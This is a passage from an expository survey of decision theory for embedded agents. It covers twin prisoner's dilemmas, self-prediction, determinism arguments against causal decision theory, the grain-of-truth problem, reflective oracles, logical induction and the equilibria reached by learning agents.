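| Both defect | Independent | 0 | 1 |

The player should cooperate in both cases if the moves always match and defect in both if they are independent. Other limits give results in between. Suppose the player is certain that both will defect, and that in the nearby beliefs its twin cooperates in a fraction *r* of the rare cases where the player does. Cooperating is then worth 2*r*, which beats defecting if *r* is more than one half. Observation can't determine *r*, because all these beliefs agree about what will happen.

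In another version, Meulemans and colleagues take the missing probabilities from a separate distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows. For example, a designer who always trains an agent against itself might allow only universes where both players have the same policy. An agent that considers an action it never takes then concludes that it would be in a different universe from the real one. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to supply the distribution. The shared program is a good reason to make the moves of exact copies match, but the method doesn't determine how closely the moves of near-copies should match.

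### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Both the problem and these remedies depend on an agent being able to assign a probability to the choice it is now making. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that it can. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, an agent that is still choosing never assigns any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, so 0/0 never arises. On the strong version, it assigns them no probabilities at all.

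Spohn argues for the strong thesis from the idea that a person's probabilities show in the bets they will accept. Suppose someone values a cup of tea at $5 and a cup of coffee at $8, and can have only one. If she is offered a bet that costs $96 and returns $100 if she takes the tea, she should accept it and drink the tea, which with the $4 profit is worth $9 to her. But she should refuse to pay $1 for a bet that returns $3 if she takes the tea, because tea and a $2 profit are worth only $7. Normally, accepting the first bet would mean that she thinks she is at least 96 per cent likely to take the tea, and refusing the second would mean that she thinks it at most one third likely, so no single probability fits both choices.

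Rabinowicz replies that the link between probabilities and bets may be looser than this. The argument also assumes that she is certain she will take whichever drink is better once the bet is in place, so it relies on a prediction of her own choice. Each bet also changes her reasons for choosing the tea, so bets are a bad way to measure how likely she was to choose it without one.

Rabinowicz also asks what happens to a prediction an agent made before deliberating. Yesterday the agent may have had good evidence that she would probably choose coffee today. If the strong thesis is true, she must give up this estimate when she starts to deliberate, although she still has the evidence and remembers how she reached the estimate. A defender of the thesis could say that she keeps the estimate as an observer of herself but cannot use it as the person choosing.

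Levi maintained his view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, agrees with him that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify those acts, but considers such beliefs essential to human agency. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek answers the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several uses for probabilities for one's own acts.

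EDT might still be viable even if the strong thesis is true. It uses the probabilities of outcomes given actions, and Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have these without having probabilities for the actions themselves. But he adds that an agent with conditional probabilities in both directions may be able to work out the probabilities of the actions. In the office example, only one overall probability of looking at cat pictures, 32 per cent, is consistent with the chances of looking in bad air and in good air and the chances of bad air given looking and given working. A naturalistic model that explains an agent's actions by their causes will often include enough of these conditional probabilities to predict the actions.

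Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a probability. Spohn has a good case if a probability has to be a willingness to bet. But if it can be a number that an agent uses to make predictions, a designer can give the agent a self-model that produces one. The best-response agents of Meulemans and colleagues have such a self-model, but they ignore its predictions when they choose actions.

### When the past has settled the choice

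An agent may be unsure what it will do and still believe that the past and the laws of nature have already settled it. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Suzie believes this and also believes that she chooses freely. Someone offers her two bets on a proposition *P*, which is that the state of the world on Christmas Day 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand. She must take one bet by raising her hand or the other by lowering it:

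| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Lower** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie can't affect the distant past, so on CDT the probability of *P* is the same whether she raises or lowers her hand, and raising it is exactly $9 better. But if she raises it, nothing determined that she would lower it, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, *P* is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses, so EDT recommends lowering it.

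As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, two of the four cells can't occur. If a causalist removed them, CDT would also recommend that Suzie lower her hand. Ahmed replies that CDT requires all four cells. Before she decides, Suzie thinks *P* may well be true, so CDT gives weight to what she would win by raising her hand if it is.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is stronger evidence against CDT. Many philosophers would take both boxes, but everyone he asked about this case would lower their hand. Even the causalists would, and they denied that CDT recommends anything else. Determinism is also easier to believe in than a perfect predictor.

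Rejecting determinism does not remove the difficulty. Suppose that, under laws involving chance, some ancient condition is 20 per cent likely to have held if Suzie raises her hand and 80 per cent likely if she lowers it. If she raises it, she wins $3 if the condition held and loses $1 if it did not. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if the condition held and loses $3 if it did not. On average, she loses 20 cents by raising her hand and wins 20 cents by lowering it. CDT still recommends raising, because it leaves her $2 better off whether or not the condition held.

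As *Decision-making under determinism* explains, the past and the laws are outside the agent's control, but together they determine what the agent does. Nobody can hold both fixed and vary the choice. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) turned this into a proof. Let *D* be a deterministic theory that an agent thinks is more likely than not, and let *H* be the proposition that *D* and the state of the world in 1900 together entail that the agent now raises its hand. Suppose *D* has probability *d* and *H* has probability *h*, whichever action the agent supposes it takes.

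- If the agent supposes that it raises its hand, *D* can be true only if *H* is true, so *d* ≤ *h*.
- If it supposes that it does not, *D* can be true only if *H* is false, so *d* ≤ 1 − *h*.

Adding these gives 2*d* ≤ 1, so *d* is at most one half, which contradicts the assumption. So the agent's probability for the laws or for the past must depend on which action it supposes it takes.

If the agent cares only about telling the truth, and raising its hand means endorsing *D*, it should raise its hand. If it badly wants *H* to be true and slightly prefers to keep its hand down, the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and a causalist should keep the hand down. Elga proved that no theory can deliver both verdicts in all such cases if it rates each option by its expected value on the supposition that one takes it. Such theories include EDT and the best-known versions of CDT.

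Causalists disagree about what to give up. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if someone had acted differently, the distant past would have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the actual laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* argues that this account is at fault and suggests adding impossible worlds to it. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) develops an account in which neither the past nor the laws would have been different. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) rejects Elga's assumption that a causalist must handle both problems by counterfactual supposition from the same starting probabilities.

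In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Kment proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision does not affect. If Suzie's raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws, *P* is false and she loses $1, so this rule recommends lowering it. The rule can still recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes if either choice is compatible with either prediction.

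But an agent certain of determinism knows that only one of its options is compatible with the past and the laws. Assuming that a given option is the compatible one looks very much like treating the choice as evidence, so a causalist has to explain why this assumption does not lead to taking one box. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon has similar doubts about another proposal, by Sandgren and Williamson, which leaves some impossible combinations out of the calculation.

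### Causes from the agent's point of view

A causalist could also accept that Suzie's choice causes the ancient state. This is less strange if the idea of a cause comes from what agents can use as a means. Lewis held that nothing deserves to be called a chance unless knowing it can guide rational degrees of belief. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, extends this idea to causes, requiring that beliefs about them guide the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deciding. If taking one box is such good evidence of the million, he would describe Newcomb's problem as a case of strange causation, in which CDT also recommends one box.

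*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) uses an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. After several months of doing this, he looks into it and finds no ordinary reason why no bills have come. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem.

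They argue that causalists face a dilemma. If causes are defined by something other than rational action, such as by coming before their effects, causalists need to explain why a rational person should always respect that definition. If causes are defined by what it is rational to do, we have to know whether to say "Click!" before we can know what saying it causes, so we can't use CDT to decide whether to say it. The second option makes CDT and EDT agree, but only because CDT no longer has independent implications in disputed cases.

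Ahmed considers a similar view of causation as a reply to his own argument. On this view, Suzie's hand would be a cause of the ancient state, so CDT would tell her to lower it. But under determinism, every human action would also be a cause of all the past events that determined it, and Ahmed does not think a theory with this result is still about causation. He allows that someone who accepts the result could take his argument to show that, if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

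Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agents act as if their actions determine which universe they live in, which might suggest something similar. Suppose all of an agent's hypotheses are deterministic universes. Each one specifies everything the agent will do, so an action rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else at that point. The agent works out the average reward in the universes that each action would leave, and takes the action with the highest average. Suppose it gives equal weight to a universe in which it and its twin both cooperate, with a reward of 2, and one in which they both defect, with a reward of 1. Cooperating leaves only the first universe and defecting leaves only the second, so the agent cooperates, which means it is in the better universe.

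The agent need not have changed the past to end up in the first universe. That would mean making something that had already happened one way happen another way. But if the first universe is the real one, it was real all along, and the agent's calculation and its decision to cooperate were always part of it. The second universe was only ever a possibility in the agent's beliefs. Dummett makes the same distinction about the envelope. The man need not think that saying "Click!" turns a bill into a letter from a friend, only that when he says it, nobody has sent him a bill.

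A causalist can accept this description and still object that the agent chooses its action for what the action is evidence of. The description also applies only while the agent doesn't know what it will do. If the agent had already proved from its own code that it would cooperate, it would give no weight to the universe in which both defect, and the value of defecting would depend on how the designer had told it to handle that case.

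## Whether an agent can correctly predict a world that contains it

In most of the examples so far, the agent's list of hypotheses included the true one. For instance, the player who was unsure whether its universe was friendly or hostile was in one of the two. In general, a learner can only assume that its list includes the truth, and this assumption is harder to satisfy when the true hypothesis has to include the learner.

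If the list does include the truth, learning works very well. Let *w* be the weight that the agent's prior gives to the universe it is really in. Add up the expected errors of all its predictions over its whole life, using a standard measure of error called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By a result that goes back to Solomonoff, the total in bits is at most

> −log₂ w

If *w* is 1/1024, the total is at most 10 bits even if the agent makes a million predictions, so almost all of them have to be nearly right. Meulemans and colleagues show that the agent's predictions of both its own actions and its percepts approach the true probabilities. The proof doesn't require the future to resemble the past, so the universe can contain other agents that are still learning. But if *w* is 0, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. The condition that *w* is positive is called the *grain of truth*.

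### Adding the agent to its own list

AIXI is not computable, so its list of computable environments leaves out any that contains a second AIXI. A dualistic agent has this problem only when its environment contains another agent as powerful as itself, but an agent that models universes always has it, because every universe it could be in contains the agent itself.

Adding the missing agent to the list changes the agent. Suppose Ann and Ben each put down a coin in every round. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each believes that the other either always plays heads or always plays tails. Ann's best plan is to copy what she sees Ben play, and Ben's is to do the opposite of what he sees Ann play. If both start with heads, Ann plays heads again in the second round and Ben plays tails. Ann has now seen Ben play both sides, which rules out both of her hypotheses.

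Ann could add Ben's rule to her list. But if she becomes convinced that Ben always plays the opposite of her last coin, her best reply is to alternate heads and tails, which is not on Ben's list. If Ben adds it, his best reply changes too, and so on.

The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large list of hypotheses that includes the agents that use it to plan. For embedded agents, Meulemans and colleagues want the list to include every computable universe and every universe that results from putting such agents into a computable environment. They also want it to include as few other uncomputable universes as possible.

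### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI is the simplest way to embed AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward given that action. It has no grain of truth, meaning that no hypothesis on its list generates its real history. This is because its actions come from planning, which is harder to compute than any hypothesis on the list.

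Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, and ask what the agent can still learn about its percepts. Some sequences of actions can prevent it from learning an environment that merely returns each action as the percept. The proof adapts an older theorem about Solomonoff's method. If a sequence as a whole follows no computable rule, the method can fail to predict every second bit even when each of those bits copies the one before it, a pattern a person would see immediately.

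Rescaling the agent's predictions to sum to 1 helps. Suppose that after action 1, the agent gives probability 0.6 to percept 1 and 0.05 to percept 0. The remaining 0.35 goes to neither percept, because some programs may print nothing more. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 raises them to about 0.92 and 0.08. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent that always does this becomes practically certain of the right percept in any deterministic environment on its list, whatever the actions, provided the percepts never stop. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

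The negative result is about the worst case, and joint AIXI's own planning may never produce one of the bad sequences. Still, joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has in this environment.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps AIXI's guarantee. It uses only each hypothesis's predictions of percepts given actions, and only percepts change the weights. Some hypotheses treat actions as evidence, and these gain weight if they predict percepts well. Wyeth and Hutter see this mixture as a compromise between the two decision theories, in which each gains or loses influence according to a causal standard.

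### A machine that does the opposite

Giving an agent a grain of truth requires dealing with self-reference. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) begins with programs that try to predict each other. One program can predict another by simulating it, but if each simulates the other, neither ever finishes. With a perfect method of prediction, a program could also predict its own output and then output something else.

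Computer scientists study such problems with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. The best-known kind determines whether a given program will ever stop. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that Solomonoff's method needs such an oracle to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that run forever. But the oracle covers only machines that have no oracle, and the predictor now has one, so its hypotheses still don't include the predictor itself.

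A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability equals *p*.

Now take a machine that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite:

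1. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0. Its probability of outputting 1 is 0, so the answer is wrong.
2. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, and the answer is wrong again.
3. If the oracle answers yes 30 per cent of the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability 70 per cent. That is greater than 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered yes.
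4. If the oracle answers yes exactly half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The two probabilities in the question are equal, so a random answer is allowed.

Only the last case is consistent. The oracle gets the machine's probability right, although nobody could say in advance which bit will come out.

Ann and Ben's problem has the same solution. Suppose each asks whether the other is more than 50 per cent likely to play heads, and then plays the better reply. If Ben were more likely to play heads, Ann would be certain to play heads, so Ben would be certain to play tails, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if Ben is more likely to play tails, or if Ann is more likely to play either side. The answers are therefore consistent only if both play heads exactly half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of their game.

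*Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once. The oracle must also answer questions about machines that may never finish. Suppose a machine outputs 1 in 30 per cent of runs, outputs 0 in 50 per cent and runs forever in the rest. The oracle can use any number from 30 to 50 per cent as the probability of a 1, as long as it uses the same number in every answer about that machine.

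*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* solves the problem for dualistic agents whose hypotheses are environments that run on machines with a reflective oracle. It proves that the best policy for such a Bayesian agent also runs on one of these machines, provided that a program can approximate the agent's prior from below. The agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other, equally powerful Bayesian agents. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, and Meulemans and colleagues independently applied the same idea to agents that predict their actions and percepts together and treat their actions as evidence, which gives these agents the grain of truth that joint AIXI lacks.

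No program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but for some of these oracles, a program can make a series of guesses about each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when this has happened. Wyeth and Hutter think this kind of approximation makes AIXI with a reflective oracle a serious approach to embedded agency, since nobody has shown that AIXI itself is so easy to approximate.

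All the agents have to share one oracle, and this assumption is harder to defend. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each asks an oracle whether the other is more likely than not to keep left, then keeps left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. One reflective oracle can answer yes to both drivers, and another can answer no to both. If the drivers use different oracles, one keeps left, the other keeps right, and they collide, even though each oracle is consistent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* accepts that the assumption is hard to justify in general, but suggests that a shared oracle might be reasonable for people from a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

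### An oracle for the agent's own predictions

Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers questions about one predictor, such as "Is the probability that the next bit is 1, given this history, greater than *p*?" The predictor is a weighted average over all universes that can consult the oracle, within certain limits, and some of those universes contain agents that use the predictor. The definition is circular, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent predictor exists. There may be several. The two constructions compare as follows:

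| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions are about** | Any single machine | The average over all universes |
| **If a machine never finishes** | The oracle assigns the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability adds nothing to the average |
| **Priors** | Agents can have different ones | All agents share one |
| **Questions per output bit** | Unlimited | Limited |
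| **Planning** | Can be exact and unlimited | Approximate, a finite number of steps ahead |

The arbitrary probabilities do not stop a predictor with a reflective oracle from becoming accurate in any computable universe that keeps producing output. The shared prior is a bigger restriction, since real agents have different histories and designers. But the inductor is closer to the predictive models that developers train. Meulemans and colleagues compare it to a transformer, the usual kind of network in language models, trained on records of agents that predict each other. The network predicts directly, without simulating one agent's model of another's model and so on.

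Both constructions solve the grain-of-truth problem for embedded agents, because a universe that combines such agents with a suitable environment is on the agents' own list of possible universes. Agents that use the inductor, however, can only approximate the best plan. Wyeth and Hutter note that the reflective version of AIXI is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself.

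### Why simple universes contain similar agents

A grain of truth ensures good predictions in the long run. To predict a copy early on, the agent also needs a prior that links its policy to its environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of this link by

> S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

*w*(π, ν) is the weight of the universe that combines policy π with environment ν, *w*(π) is the total weight of all universes with that policy, and *w*(ν) is the total weight of all universes with that environment. In the example of the friendly and hostile universes, all three weights are 1/2 for the friendly universe, so *S* is 1 bit. The bound on the total error is also 1 bit. If the agent had separate weights for policies and environments, the bound would be 2 bits, because it would have to learn about each separately. The bounds are only upper limits, so a higher *S* doesn't always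 mean fewer errors.

With the Solomonoff prior, *S* is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the policy and the environment together. If both contain the same 1,000-bit program, a joint description includes it only once, which saves almost 1,000 bits. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that the link exists for every choice. *S* has no upper bound across all pairs of policies and environments.

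An agent with this prior over universes therefore can't treat itself and its surroundings as completely independent. This is the best argument that expecting similar agents to act alike follows from a preference for simple explanations rather than from a special assumption. The argument doesn't establish how similar the agent is to any particular neighbour, and the agent's estimate of that still depends on the choice of machine.

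### Agents with limited time

Real agents have no oracles. Demski and Garrabrant require an embedded agent's models to fit inside the world they represent, so the agent cannot simulate every computable universe. Even an agent that has its own source code may not have time to work out what the code will output.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a theory of probability for this situation, called logical induction. It gives probabilities to statements that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or disprove, including statements about what programs output. It can be thought of as a betting market, where a statement's probability is the price, between 0 and 1, of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are all the betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. A *logical inductor* sets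 prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a slow program outputs 1 on 70 per cent of its inputs, with no pattern that a fast program could detect. If the price of "it outputs 1" stayed at 0.5, a trader could buy every time and make 0.2 per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 0.7. In this way, an agent can get sensible probabilities for its own future outputs long before it could calculate them.

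The market can also price statements about its own prices. Take the statement that its own price today is less than 1/2. If the price is 0.4, the statement is true, and a trader can pay 0.4 for a share that pays 1. If the price is 0.6, the statement is false, and a trader can profit by selling. With a new statement of this kind each day, the prices have to approach 1/2, which matches the reflective oracle's answer to the machine that does the opposite.

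A computer can calculate such prices, although much too slowly to be practical. The method also needs no grain of truth, since no trader needs a correct model of the agent. But the guarantee is about the long run. The price of any one statement can be badly wrong for a long time, so the method is little help to a player who will face its copy only once.

Logical induction is also a theory of belief and does not specify how to choose. If an agent bases its decisions on a logical inductor's prices, those prices may never become accurate for actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose a trader correctly expects the copy to cooperate if the agent does. The trader can bet that the copy will cooperate, with the bet called off if the agent defects. If the agent always defects, every such bet is called off and the trader never earns anything. The price of this bet can therefore stay low, and the agent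 can keep defecting because of it.

### What such agents do when they meet

When several agents with a grain of truth play a game repeatedly, their predictions become accurate. Whether they cooperate is a separate question, which game theorists usually study by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player has reason to change its own.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's policy is a best reply to the others' policies, which the player holds fixed when it considers changing its own. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, even if the players are exact copies of each other.

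A *correlated equilibrium* also allows a device to send each player a private signal, as traffic lights do at a crossroads. Each driver does best by following the lights if the others do. But a driver who considers running a red light does not expect this to change the other driver's light. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher whatever the signals are, so correlated equilibrium also rules out cooperation.

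Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* by two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs when it treats its actions as evidence.
- Each agent's beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that can actually happen under the agents' policies.

The second condition does not restrict beliefs about actions an agent never takes. Suppose two players both cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, the other would cooperate with probability *s*. Defecting would then be worth 1 + 2*s*. Cooperating is worth 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if *s* is at most 1/2. By the calculation in the previous section, mutual defection is also an equilibrium when each player believes that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability at most 1/2. Exact copies could settle into either equilibrium without seeing anything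 that contradicts their beliefs.

An *embedded equilibrium* replaces these private beliefs with a rule that all the agents share. The rule uses the true probabilities for actions that an agent sometimes takes. For actions the agent never takes, the rule uses *q*, the distribution described earlier over the universes that nature or a designer allows. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria match no embedded equilibrium.

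The choice of *q* decides what counts as an equilibrium in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each cell below compares what a player gets by keeping to its move with what it expects from switching:

| Universes under q | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Players always have the same policy** | Equilibrium (2 against 1) | No equilibrium (1 against 2) |
| **Independent policies, 25% cooperate** | Equilibrium (2 against 1.5) | Equilibrium (1 against 0.5) |
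| **Independent policies, 75% cooperate** | No equilibrium (2 against 2.5) | No equilibrium (1 against 1.5) |

The middle row is odd because mutual cooperation qualifies even though *q* includes no similarity between the players. A player that cooperates is certain that its twin cooperates too. When it considers defecting, it switches to *q*, under which most players defect. The definition therefore allows cooperation between copies, but also some cooperation that doesn't depend on the players being copies.

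Spohn's dependency equilibrium, mentioned earlier in connection with distant agents, is closely related. In it, the players' moves can be correlated even when each player might make any of several moves. Suppose two players both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and mismatch in each of the two possible ways with probability 1/8. If a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/4, and the player's expected payoff is 1.5. If the player defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, and the expected payoff is again 1.5. Neither move is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

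It can't be a subjective embedded equilibrium in the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, because the players in those games choose independently in each round, given the history they have all seen. If each cooperates half the time, their moves match only half the time, and correct beliefs must reflect this. The payoff from defecting is then higher by 1. In an exact equilibrium of this kind, an agent's beliefs can link its own move to the other player's only for moves it is certain not to make. Lasting cooperation between copies therefore depends on each one's belief about what would happen if it defected, which neither ever tests.

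### What learning guarantees

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that dualistic Bayesian players with a grain of truth eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game. Meulemans and colleagues prove similar theorems for embedded agents. They assume that each agent has a grain of truth, gives every available action a positive probability, and plays an exact best response to its beliefs. With high probability, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium whose type depends on the setting:

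| Setting | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Repeated game in which everyone sees all moves and knows their own payoffs | Subjective embedded |
| The same, and all agents start with the same beliefs | Embedded |
| Any environment, including ones with private observations | Subjective embedded, with each agent's private history as its signal |

The last theorem covers agents with a reflective oracle, whose grain of truth is proved rather than assumed, but it is also the weakest. Meulemans and colleagues show that in the general setting, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, and that the same is true of the corresponding equilibrium for dualistic agents. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would bring a reward of 0 forever. It then never departs from the routine, and all its predictions about what happens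 can be correct. A grain of truth therefore makes an agent's predictions accurate on the course it follows, but does not ensure that the course is a good one.

Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps can do badly even by the standard of their own beliefs. Self-AIXI, for example, chooses its current action and relies on its self-model to predict its later ones. Suppose such an agent can take a reward of 1 or enter a corridor. At the end of the corridor, turning left brings 10 and turning right brings nothing. If the agent's prior makes it 95 per cent sure that it would turn right, it values the corridor at only 0.5, so it takes the 1. If it entered the corridor, it would reconsider at the end and turn left. But it never enters, so it never finds out that its self-model is wrong. An agent that planned both steps would see that it could get 10.

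Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can be permanent. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment, together with a universal machine for measuring the lengths of programs, in which an agent with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. The theorem also applies to Self-AIXI, and it refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that a condition they needed for convergence holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Wyeth had also argued, without a rigorous proof, that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI.

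The failure depends on an unlucky choice of universal machine, and an agent can avoid it by planning further ahead as time goes on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the number of steps agents plan ahead grows without limit and the errors in their calculations shrink to zero, play again approaches a subjective equilibrium. This works with the reflective universal inductor, which allows only a limited number of questions for each bit of output. An agent with wrong beliefs about the corridor itself would still stay out, however far ahead it planned.
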